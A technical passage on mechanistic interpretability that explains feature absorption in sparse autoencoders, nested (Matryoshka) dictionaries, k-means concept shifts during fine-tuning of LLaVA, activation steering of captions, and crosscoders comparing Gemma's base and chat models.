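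Absorption can also occur in an SAE without a penalty on coefficients. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of active latents per activation, on 12 concepts. The general concept was present in 40% of activations, and the specific one in 60% of those. They allowed an average of two active latents, slightly fewer than the average of 2.14 concepts present. Full absorption lowers the average number of latents needed from 2.14 to 1.90, which is within the limit of two, but the general latent would then fire on 16% of activations instead of 40%.

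The same pressure can remove the specific latents instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", where several members can be present at once. Suppose k members are present, and each differs from the shared family direction by a part of length α. Coding them separately costs kλ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the family latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The single latent is cheaper when

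λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 if two members are present and 0.375 if three are. In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

First letters are a good test for real models because the right answer is known for every word. A language model receives "short" as a single token, so it has to learn the spelling. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier whose weights define that letter's direction in the activation space.

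For each letter, they then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the best match for S was latent 6510. It detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, and someone looking at the words that activate it would likely label it "starts with S".

Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the letter direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the letter direction to the activation.

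Similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses this part of latent 1085 to spell, so Chanin and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so neither the other latents nor the part of the activation that the SAE misses could make up for the loss.

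The model might still have recognized the word from latent 1085 and worked out the letter in a later layer. A second test checked this. The researchers removed the letter direction p from the latent's dictionary vector v:

v′ = v − (v·p)p

They then deleted only the remaining part, v′, from the activation and left the letter component in place. This had no significant effect on the answer. The two tests show that the model gets the S in "short" from the small letter component of latent 1085 and doesn't need the rest of the latent's vector for the task.

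The activation contains the letter direction and the model uses it, so the gap is in the SAE's code. But the tests cover one word in a spelling prompt and don't show how the model uses latent 1085 in ordinary text.

Another experiment switched off the latent for the correct letter and switched on the latent for a different letter, to change the model's answer. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, but even there it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain this, since switching off the main latent does nothing if another latent carries the letter.

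### Missed words and false alarms

No SAE latent matched the probes at detecting first letters. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents had high precision but low recall, meaning that they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, the letter latents fired on most of the correct words but also on words starting with other letters.

Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, with F1 highest at the lowest L0 for rare letters such as Z and at around 30 to 50 for others.

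Some words are missed because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". An analyst can correct for this by counting a word as starting with L if either latent fires. Absorption is harder to correct because a reader can't guess the exceptions from the latent's label, and a different latent may fire on each one.

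To tell splitting from absorption, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a classifier one at a time. If the next latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if some other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer when deleted and pointed at least slightly along the letter direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

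Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they had trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

This measure is conservative because it misses words on which the main latent fires weakly and words whose letter is shared among several absorbing latents. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer, so deleting latents at the original word has little effect.

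### Measuring partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, extended the measure to cover these cases. They replaced the deletion test with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the letter direction. Latent i contributes uᵢ(vᵢ·p), which is the formula for crediting a class score to concepts, with the probe direction p in place of the classifier's weights. If M is the total contribution of the main latents and A that of the absorbing latents, the score for a word is

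A / (A + M)

The score is zero if the main latents account for the whole letter component of the activation. Otherwise it is the share of that component that comes from other latents. Suppose the main latent contributes 2 and two absorbing latents contribute 3 each. Absorption would be zero under the original measure because the main latent is active, while the new score is 6/8, or 0.75. Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over all words the probe classifies correctly. Because the calculation involves no deletion, it works at every layer.

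The absorption score may also overcount. The default settings treat any other latent with a positive contribution as absorbing, however small the contribution, and ignore negative contributions. If two unrelated latents contribute +1 and −1, their contributions cancel in the activation, but the score still counts the +1. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be ordinary interference between overlapping directions.

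Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found, as the earlier study had, that absorption decreased as L0 rose and increased with dictionary size. Raising L0 alone isn't a good way to reduce absorption, though, because Chanin and colleagues found false alarms at high values.

Reconstruction quality can't reveal absorption, since the toy SAE reconstructed its activations perfectly despite it. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an SAE can score 0.99 on reconstruction while 5% of its latents behave incorrectly, if the others compensate.

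### What a count of active latents leaves out

An SAE is a soft method, but training it to use few latents pushes it towards hard assignment where concepts are nested. A person would label "short" both as the word "short" and as a word starting with S. With full absorption, only the latent for the word "short" activates, and the one for words starting with S does not. This affects only nested concepts, so the same token can still activate latents for unrelated concepts, such as its part of speech or the topic of the sentence.

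Counting the inputs on which a latent fires can therefore understate how common its concept is. In the toy experiment, the general latent fires on 20% of activations, although its concept is present in 25%. The count also depends on the dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an SAE with 300 latents, trained on a small model of children's stories, in which one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents for the same model, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name has its own latent. Someone comparing the two counts might conclude that the model represents female words less often, when only the dictionary has changed. (Crosscoders, which share one code between two models, have sparsity artifacts of their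 own.)

False alarms, as well as absorption, can cause errors in such counts. At a high L0, false alarms can outnumber the missed words, which makes the count too high.

When the general latent is fully absorbed, its coefficient is zero, so keeping the whole code instead of only its largest entry doesn't recover the general concept. Keeping the whole code does help when absorption is partial. In the toy example, the general latent is still active at 0.22, so counting every active latent finds both concepts, but keeping only the largest coefficient, 1.27, drops the general one.

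Adding up all the latents' contributions along the letter direction would recover the information that "short" starts with S. But this requires knowing the direction, which in these experiments came from a probe trained on labelled words. A researcher who has the probe can use it directly, and it detected first letters better than any latent did.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-studied remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested levels, the smallest containing the first 2,048. Each level has to reconstruct the activation using only the latents it contains, and training minimizes the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

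The toy example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the general latent. If this latent fires on g + s, the inner level reconstructs g but not s, so the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner level reconstructs neither, and the error is 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now increases the inner level's reconstruction error.

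On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary batch TopK SAE at an L0 of 40:

| | Batch TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The loss of two points of explained variance seems acceptable for anyone who wants to know which inputs contain a concept, but it matters more if the aim is to reconstruct activations precisely.

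A less visible drawback is that the inner levels are small dictionaries, which tend to mix concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a general concept that occurred in 25% of activations and a specific one that occurred in 5%. The latent pointed mostly towards the general concept, but it was also about a quarter as similar to the specific one. They call this hedging. It reduces the reconstruction error, as does the mixing that occurs when L0 is too low.

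In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. Using a narrower SAE to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* makes the two effects partly cancel by giving the errors of the inner levels less weight. In a toy example with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards gave better results on several tests than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption stayed low. But a single set of weights can't balance the two effects for every concept.

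Some of the wider evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since become less convincing. They did especially well on two SAEBench tests of whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without damaging others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both tests can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains, and advises against using them. Chanin didn't examine the absorption measure, so these findings don't affect the drop from 0.49 to 0.05. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs already use Matryoshka training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

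### Penalties that compare inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace absorption to penalties that treat each input separately. Their alternative takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared coefficients over a batch of inputs, then adds the results for pairs of latents that point in similar directions.

Take five inputs in the proportions of the toy experiment, four with only the general concept and one with both:

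| Penalty | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of coefficients | 6 | 5.41 |
| Sum of square roots over the batch | √5 + √1 = 3.24 | √4 + √2 = 3.41 |

The first two penalties favour absorption, while the last favours separate latents but doesn't rule out partial absorption. In this example the sum is lowest, at 3.16, when the specific latent takes over a third of g. The full method discourages partial absorption too, because it also multiplies each pair's penalty by the squared similarity of the two latents, which is zero when they are at right angles.

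Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty counteracts absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their SAEs. The exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption. Jin and colleagues also report that the penalty reduces absorption and splitting with no loss of reconstruction quality, which would mean it loses less reconstruction quality than nested dictionaries do.

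Changing the structure of the SAE's latent code can also reduce absorption. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents an SAE whose latents fire only when two simpler units are both active. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE tended to have less absorption than a TopK SAE at L0 values from 8 to 64, and about as much splitting.

Most of these comparisons use first letters, including the evaluation of *Tree SAE* (2026), a method that learns a hierarchy of latents directly. First letters are an unusually clean example of nesting because every word has exactly one, so a remedy that works for them may not work as well for "deception" or "legal language". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which are closer to what analysts usually want to count.

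## Tracking concept change when a multimodal model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning changes a network's activations, so an analyst tracking a concept has to find it in both versions of the model and decide which new concept corresponds to the old one. Khayatan and colleagues used k-means, a hard-assignment method, to study these changes in a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. K-means groups the photos separately for each version, so a concept can appear to change simply because some photos moved to another group.

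### Three fine-tunings of LLaVA

The main experiments use LLaVA, in which an image encoder processes the photo, a small connector turns the result into tokens, and a language model with 7 billion parameters generates text from those tokens. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA separately on three subsets of Visual Genome, a large collection of photos with written descriptions. They chose the samples by keyword. About 27,000 mention places, such as "beach" or "museum", 21,000 mention colours, and 5,000 mention sentiments, such as "proud" or "gloomy".

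To extract concepts, the researchers picked words such as "dog", "bus" and "person" and recorded the activation at each word for each of many COCO photos. K-means then divided the photos for each word into 20 groups, one per concept. They did this separately for the original model and each fine-tuned model. They interpreted each concept using the photos that activated it most and the words that the language model's output layer scored highest for the concept vector.

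They say they chose k-means because it is simple and makes arithmetic on concepts straightforward. Each concept is the average activation of a group of photos, so subtracting one concept from another gives the difference between the two groups' averages. A direction from another kind of dictionary may not correspond to any group of photos.

### Different concepts with the same words

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a disadvantage of k-means. In it, Parekh and colleagues developed a concept extraction method called CoX-LMM, tried it with several kinds of dictionary, and preferred Semi-NMF, the variant of NMF that accepts negative activations.

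They then measured how many of a concept's words also appear in the word lists of the other concepts in the same dictionary. The table gives the average for LLaVA and for DePALM, a captioning model whose language model had no training on images.

| Word | DePALM, k-means | DePALM, Semi-NMF | LLaVA, k-means | LLaVA, Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50% | 9% | 43% | 15% |
| bus | 49% | 18% | 52% | 12% |
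| train | 37% | 11% | 38% | 9% |
| cat | 50% | 15% | 55% | 17% |

In most of these comparisons, k-means concepts share three to four times as many words as Semi-NMF concepts do. This is probably because all k-means centroids share an average activation, which puts the same general words near the top of every list. Semi-NMF can put what the photos have in common into one concept and use the others for differences such as fur colour.

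Semi-NMF and k-means described new photos about equally well. Parekh and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well the words of a photo's most active concept fitted the photo. In DePALM, Semi-NMF was slightly better for "dog" and "cat", and k-means for "bus" and "train". PCA's concepts shared almost no words, but their words fitted the photos less well. The words of a k-means concept can therefore fit a photo well but hardly distinguish the concept from its neighbours.

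### How much the concepts changed

Khayatan and colleagues also used shared words to measure change. For each original concept, they found the fine-tuned concept with the highest cosine similarity and calculated the percentage of the original concept's words that were also on the fine-tuned concept's list. This percentage varied widely between concepts and between the three fine-tunings.

Khayatan and colleagues describe two kinds of change. Refined concepts keep a relatively high overlap and become more specialized. For example, after fine-tuning on places, a concept with the words "view", "city", "black" and "street" matched one with "building", "tall", "city" and "street". Concepts that change completely have a relatively low overlap. For example, one with "large", "shot", "middle" and "photograph" matched one with "zoo", "bunch", "green" and "forest". On their project page, they add that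 a few concepts vanish altogether. But every original concept has a closest match, so a vanished concept can appear only as one with low overlap.

The overlap is a graded score, and the study gives no threshold that separates refined from completely changed concepts. Zero is also the wrong baseline. Two different "dog" concepts in LLaVA's k-means dictionary already share 43% of their words on average, and the closest of 20 concepts probably shares more than that. An overlap of 43% after fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence that a concept had survived. (The exact baseline may differ, because it depends on the layer and the length of the word lists.)

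The word lists also have a cutoff, so a word that drops just below the last place counts as lost even if its score hardly changed. Cosine similarity between the concept vectors has no such cutoff, so it is useful to report both.

Khayatan and colleagues followed the changes during training in a smaller captioning model, which requires less compute for longer fine-tuning. Both cosine similarity and word overlap fell as training continued. Among the 20 concepts for "dog", the two about hot dogs changed less than most.

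### Shift vectors

The researchers then asked whether they could predict the fine-tuned concepts by moving the original ones. For each original concept k, they collected the set Aₖ of photos for which it was the most activated concept. If photo m has the activation a_m in the original model and b_m in the fine-tuned one, the shift vector of the concept is the average change over these photos:

Δₖ = (1/|Aₖ|) Σ (b_m − a_m)

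Adding it to the original concept vₖ gives the shifted concept:

vₖ + αΔₖ

The number α controls the size of the shift and is normally 1. Only photos in Aₖ count, and they all count equally, no matter how far concept k was ahead of the other concepts.

To evaluate the shifted concepts, Khayatan and colleagues paired original and fine-tuned concepts one to one and compared word lists again. They tested 14 words on each of the three fine-tunings. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned partners than the original concepts did, though in LLaVA the shifts only partly recovered the fine-tuned concepts. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a model built on the language model OPT-6.7B, many shifted concepts had an overlap close to 100%.

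The supplement reports that, for five concepts in the smaller model, shifting the original concepts raised their cosine similarity to their fine-tuned partners from 0.60–0.72 to 0.90–0.99. This closed at least 64% of the gap to a similarity of 1 for each concept. Using 5 to 60 concepts made little difference to recovery, but extracting concepts from deeper layers improved it.

### The new average of an old group

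These results look like evidence that fine-tuning moves concepts along simple directions. With k-means, however, the shifted concept has a more direct meaning. The original concept is the average original activation of its group, so for a group of n photos

vₖ + Δₖ = (1/n) Σ a_m + (1/n) Σ (b_m − a_m) = (1/n) Σ b_m

When α is 1, the original activations cancel, so the shifted concept is the average of the fine-tuned model's activations over the photos in the old group. The fine-tuned concept is also an average of the fine-tuned model's activations, but over a new group. If the two groups contain the same photos, the two vectors are identical, however complicated the changes to individual photos' activations were.

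Recovery therefore measures how much of the old grouping remains after fine-tuning. It doesn't test whether one could have predicted the fine-tuned concepts from the original model, because calculating Δₖ requires the fine-tuned model's activations. Khayatan and colleagues point out that one can compute shifted concepts without access to the fine-tuned model, but this is true only once the shift vectors are known.

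The identity also explains why α = 1 was the best for colours and sentiments, and close to the best for places, among the values from 0 to 2 tested in the supplement. If most photos stay in the same groups, α = 1 should be nearly optimal.

(The identity holds exactly only if the shift uses all the photos whose activations formed the original concept. In the earlier version of the paper, it used only photos that both models had described with the chosen word, so the identity is approximate there.)

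Suppose there are equal numbers of photos of black and brown dogs, half of them on a beach and half in a street. Each activation has three numbers, one each for "dog", colour and place. K-means is limited to two groups. The table gives the activations before fine-tuning and after two different fine-tunings.

| Photo | Original model | Fine-tuned on places | Fine-tuned on colours |
|---|---|---|---|
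| Black dog, beach | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 3) | (4, 4, 1) |
| Black dog, street | (4, 2, −1) | (4, 2, −3) | (4, 4, −1) |
| Brown dog, beach | (4, −2, 1) | (4, −2, 3) | (4, −4, 1) |
| Brown dog, street | (4, −2, −1) | (4, −2, −3) | (4, −4, −1) |
| How k-means groups the photos | by colour | by place | by colour |

Each fine-tuning moves every photo by a distance of 2. After fine-tuning on colours, the groups stay the same and the shifted concept for black dogs, (4, 4, 0), exactly matches the new one. After fine-tuning on places, the new groups are beach and street. Half of the black dogs have moved by +2 along the place axis and the other half by −2, so their shift vector is zero. The method therefore detects no movement of the "black dog" concept and no recovery of the "beach" concept, although fine-tuning has tripled the strength of place in every photo. A soft code with separate entries for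 colour and place would record this increase directly.

### Consistent shifts and better recovery

Khayatan and colleagues expected recovery to be better when the photos in a group all move in a similar direction. They defined the consistency of a concept as the average cosine similarity between the shifts of its photos and their average, Δₖ. For recovery, let c be the cosine similarity between the original concept and its fine-tuned partner, and s the similarity after the shift:

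recovery = (s − c) / c

They calculated both for the concepts of the words "dog", "person", "bus" and "car". The correlation was positive and statistically significant for all three fine-tunings.

| Fine-tuning | Correlation between consistency and recovery | Share of variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.58 | 34% |
| Colours | 0.65 | 42% |
| Sentiments | 0.45 | 20% |

To interpret a consistency score, one needs to know what unrelated shifts would give. Suppose the n photos in a group have shifts of the same length L, all at right angles to each other. The average shift has length L/√n. The dot product of each individual shift with the average is L²/n, so their cosine similarity is

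(L²/n) / (L × L/√n) = 1/√n

The baseline is thus 0.10 for 100 photos, but 0.50 for four and 0.71 for two. A group with one photo always has a consistency of 1. Small groups can score high just because they are small, so it would help to report group sizes next to the scores.

The scores in the study lie mostly between about 0.6 and 0.95, far above this baseline for groups of a typical size. In CoX-LMM, Parekh and colleagues had 3,693 training photos for "dog" and 1,329 for "car". With 20 concepts, the groups would average about 185 and 66 photos, giving baselines of 0.07 and 0.12. The numbers may be different for LLaVA, but the shifts within its groups clearly share a direction.

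This common direction may not be specific to the concept, since fine-tuning on colours might move all the "dog" activations the same way, whatever kind of dog is in the photo. Suppose each photo's shift is the sum of an overall shift and a random part of the same length at right angles to it. Any large group then has a consistency of about 0.71, even if photos are grouped at random. Comparing the real groups with randomly reshuffled ones would show how much of the consistency comes from the concepts. One could also subtract the average shift for the word before comparing concepts.

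Part of the correlation also follows from how the two measures are defined. If all shifts have the same length L, consistency equals the length of Δₖ divided by L. In the earlier version of the paper, Khayatan and colleagues found that the average length of individual shifts was similar across "dog" concepts, at about 48, 58 and 48 for the three fine-tunings, with standard deviations of 2 to 4. (They don't report how much the lengths vary within a concept.) So a more consistent concept is roughly one whose group average moved further. In that version, they also related recovery to the length of the shift vector and found a similar correlation.

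A concept that moves further also has more room to recover. Since s can't exceed 1, the highest possible recovery is 1/c − 1, which is 0.67 for a concept with a starting similarity of 0.60 but only 0.11 for one that starts at 0.90. In the colour fine-tuning example above, recovery is perfect in the ordinary sense, but the score is only 0.05 because c is 0.95. Dividing the improvement by 1 − c instead of c would give the share of the gap that the shift closed, which is 1 in this case. Recomputing the correlation with this measure would test the researchers' hypothesis better.

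### Three estimates of one change

A shift vector can correctly describe how a group moved but misrepresent how the concept the group is named after changed. Suppose a soft dictionary has two concepts, "black fur" and "beach", and the photos form two groups of equal size, with codes (0.6, 0.4) in the first and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. Fine-tuning leaves the codes and the "black fur" vector unchanged but adds d to the "beach" vector. Each photo then moves by its "beach" coefficient times d, which is 0.4d in the first group and 0.8d in the second.

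Hard assignment labels the first group "black fur" and the second "beach". The shift vector for "black fur" is therefore 0.4d, although that concept did not change. The shift vector for "beach" is 0.8d, which is too small.

One might expect a weighted average to solve this. Every photo would then contribute to both concepts, in proportion to its coefficients:

"black fur": (0.6 × 0.4d + 0.2 × 0.8d) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5d

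"beach": (0.4 × 0.4d + 0.8 × 0.8d) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.67d

Both estimates are worse than those from hard assignment. The "black fur" average now includes the second group, where "beach" is strong, and the "beach" average gives more weight to the first group, where "beach" is weak. Soft codes don't help if the method still attributes a photo's whole shift to each concept in it.

Regression instead treats the shift of a photo as a sum of changes to the concepts it contains. It looks for the changes D₁ and D₂ that best explain all the shifts, given the codes:

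0.6D₁ + 0.4D₂ = 0.4d

0.2D₁ + 0.8D₂ = 0.8d

The only solution is D₁ = 0 and D₂ = d, which is correct.

| Method | Change in "black fur" | Change in "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | d |
| Average over photos with that label | 0.4d | 0.8d |
| Average weighted by coefficients | 0.5d | 0.67d |
| Regression on the codes | 0 | d |

With real activations, there are many more photos than concepts and the equations have no exact solution, so regression finds the changes that minimize the total squared error. If every code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, these changes are exactly the shift vectors of Khayatan and colleagues. Their formula is therefore correct if each photo contains one concept, but it gives wrong results when photos contain several, as those in CoX-LMM seemed to.

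### When regression fails

Regression needs photos in which the concepts occur in different proportions. Suppose the two groups had the codes (0.6, 0.4) and (0.58, 0.42). The correct shifts would be 0.4d and 0.42d. If a small error changes the second to 0.44d, regression estimates a change of −0.4d for "black fur" and 1.6d for "beach". With the original codes, an error of the same size would have given −0.02d and 1.03d. If the proportions are identical in every photo, infinitely many answers fit equally well.

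Hard assignment avoids these wild estimates, but it doesn't separate the concepts either. When the codes are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.58, 0.42), it labels every photo "black fur", so "beach" has no photos and no shift vector.

The same limit appears in a method that learns concepts from differences between activations. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways, such as "pretty pink" and "ugly grey". They subtract one text's activation from the other's and rebuild the difference as a sum of as few concept changes as possible. They prove that under certain conditions this recovers the true concepts, up to order and scale. One condition is that no two concepts always change together. Many concepts can change in the same pair, as long as each stays fixed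 in enough other pairs.

In one test on the language model Gemma 2 2B, two concepts were correlated but at most one changed in each pair. The entries learned by the new method had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for four ordinary SAEs. The advantage was smaller on several sets of real text. On prompts about refusing requests, for example, the new method scored 0.62 and the SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.61.

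Joshi and colleagues compare two texts in one model, so the concept vectors stay fixed while the amount of each concept changes. Their proof doesn't apply directly to a fine-tuning study, which compares the same photo in two models, because fine-tuning can change both the vectors and the amounts.

Regression on the original codes has a related weakness, because it assumes that each photo's code stays the same after fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model represents the beach in some photos, the original codes for those photos have a coefficient of zero for "beach", so regression attributes the change to other concepts. Similarly, if the dictionary has no "beach" concept, regression attributes the change to concepts that tend to occur in beach photos.

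Suppose fine-tuning also adds the same vector g to every activation. In the example, each photo's coefficients sum to one, so the regression estimates become g for "black fur" and d + g for "beach". Adding a constant term to the regression doesn't help, because an overall shift is then equivalent to an equal change in every concept. The difference between the two estimates is still d, so it is safer to interpret than either estimate alone.

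A concept's name may not describe what its coefficient measures. Parekh and colleagues checked this by hand for four of their Semi-NMF concepts for "dog", using about 160 test photos. For each concept, they took the photos that activated it to more than half of its maximum and counted how many matched its name.

| Concept | Photos that matched the name |
|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% |
| Black dog | 93% |
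| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The "bulldog" concept also responded to toy dogs. If regression showed a change in this concept, the cause could be a change in how the model represents toys. Semi-NMF codes would be a reasonable starting point, but an analyst needs to check which inputs each concept responds to before interpreting its estimated change.

To compare regression with shift vectors on equal terms, one could estimate the changes from half of the photos and use them to predict the shifts for the other half. For a photo with the code (0.9, 0.1), regression in the example predicts a shift of 0.1d, while the hard method predicts 0.4d. If regression isn't clearly better on real photos, its extra assumptions aren't justified.

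### Photos near a boundary

Labels can hide large changes in the coefficients and exaggerate small ones. A photo that moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes its label, while one that moves from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.55, 0.45) keeps its label, although its coefficients have changed 20 times as much.

The shift vectors of Khayatan and colleagues use only the original model's labels, so these switches don't affect them. But k-means computes the fine-tuned concepts from the new groups, so the switches do affect recovery. When many photos lie near a boundary, a small change in their activations can produce noticeably different concepts.

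K-means can also produce different groups from the same activations if it starts from different initial centres. Running it twice on the original model, with different initial centres, would show how much regrouping happens without fine-tuning and give a baseline for the measured change. A second check is to leave out photos whose top two concepts are nearly tied. If the shift vectors or the recovery scores then change a lot, they depend on photos that have no clear label.

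### Steering with group averages

Group averages can be useful even when they don't isolate a concept. Khayatan and colleagues also used them to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its output without further training. One aim was to replace gendered words in captions, such as "man" or "girl", with neutral ones, such as "person" or "child".

They compared two ways of doing this. Coarse steering always adds the same vector, which is the difference between the average activations for neutral and gendered words. Fine-grained steering first divides the activations into five concepts with k-means, then moves each gendered concept towards the most similar neutral one. The table gives the number of gendered captions that became neutral.

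| Model | Gendered captions | Neutral after coarse steering | Neutral after fine-grained steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 | 632 |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 | 315 |
| Qwen2-VL-Instruct | 926 | 134 | 300 |

Fine-grained steering worked better on all three models, and on LLaVA it changed 80% of the captions instead of 29%. The arithmetic that motivated the choice of k-means is useful here because steering aims to move an activation from one group to another. The difference between the groups' averages is a natural vector to add, even if it combines several concepts.

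The comparison is between one group and several, so it doesn't show that hard assignment steers better than soft assignment. A soft version could give each activation a blend of the differences, weighted by the activation's similarity to each gendered concept. That would avoid an abrupt change of steering vector for activations near a boundary, but it might add parts of several vectors where one would be enough.

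## Comparing a base model with its chat version

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It has one shared code and a separate dictionary for each model, so each latent has a counterpart in the other model and there is no need to match concepts between dictionaries learned separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned to produce it. Of 1 million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 seemed specific to each model, though most of these had no clear meaning.

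Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many latents of this kind aren't specific to one model. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

### One code and two dictionaries

For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models, h_base and h_chat, and computes one code. Latent j has a coefficient fⱼ and two vectors, one per model. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations as

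h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector should have length zero, because adding anything to the base activation would only cause error. The relative norm difference therefore compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0 if only the base vector has nonzero length, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the chat vector has nonzero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9.

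The hard step gives each latent in the dictionary at most one label, while each token still has a soft code with about 100 active latents. The cut-offs for these labels are looser than the names suggest. When the chat vector is the longer one, Δ equals 1 − r/2, where r is the length of the base vector divided by that of the chat vector, so a "chat-only" latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

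### Complete shrinkage

The original crosscoder uses an L1 loss, which adds a penalty to the reconstruction errors of both models:

λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

Adding the two lengths favours latents specific to one model, because the penalty pushes a vector towards zero equally hard however short it gets. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), it would hardly push on a vector that was already short.

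This can erase a base vector that the crosscoder needs. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base model, and its latent always fires with a coefficient of 1. Let x be the length of the chat vector and y that of the base vector. With squared errors, the loss each time the latent fires is

(1 − x)² + (s − y)² + λ(x + y)

The best lengths are x = 1 − λ/2 and y = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty shortens both vectors by the same amount, which reduces a weak enough vector to zero. The table uses an exaggerated λ = 0.6 to make the effect easy to see.

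| Strength in base model | Chat vector | Base vector | Δ from true strengths | Δ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two latents look identical after training, although the base model represents one of the concepts at almost a third of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing part of the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

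### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but through other latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same unit vector, and the concept is active in both models on some tokens and in only one model on others. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. A dictionary with only the last two can reconstruct every activation equally well by activating both when the concept is active in both models.

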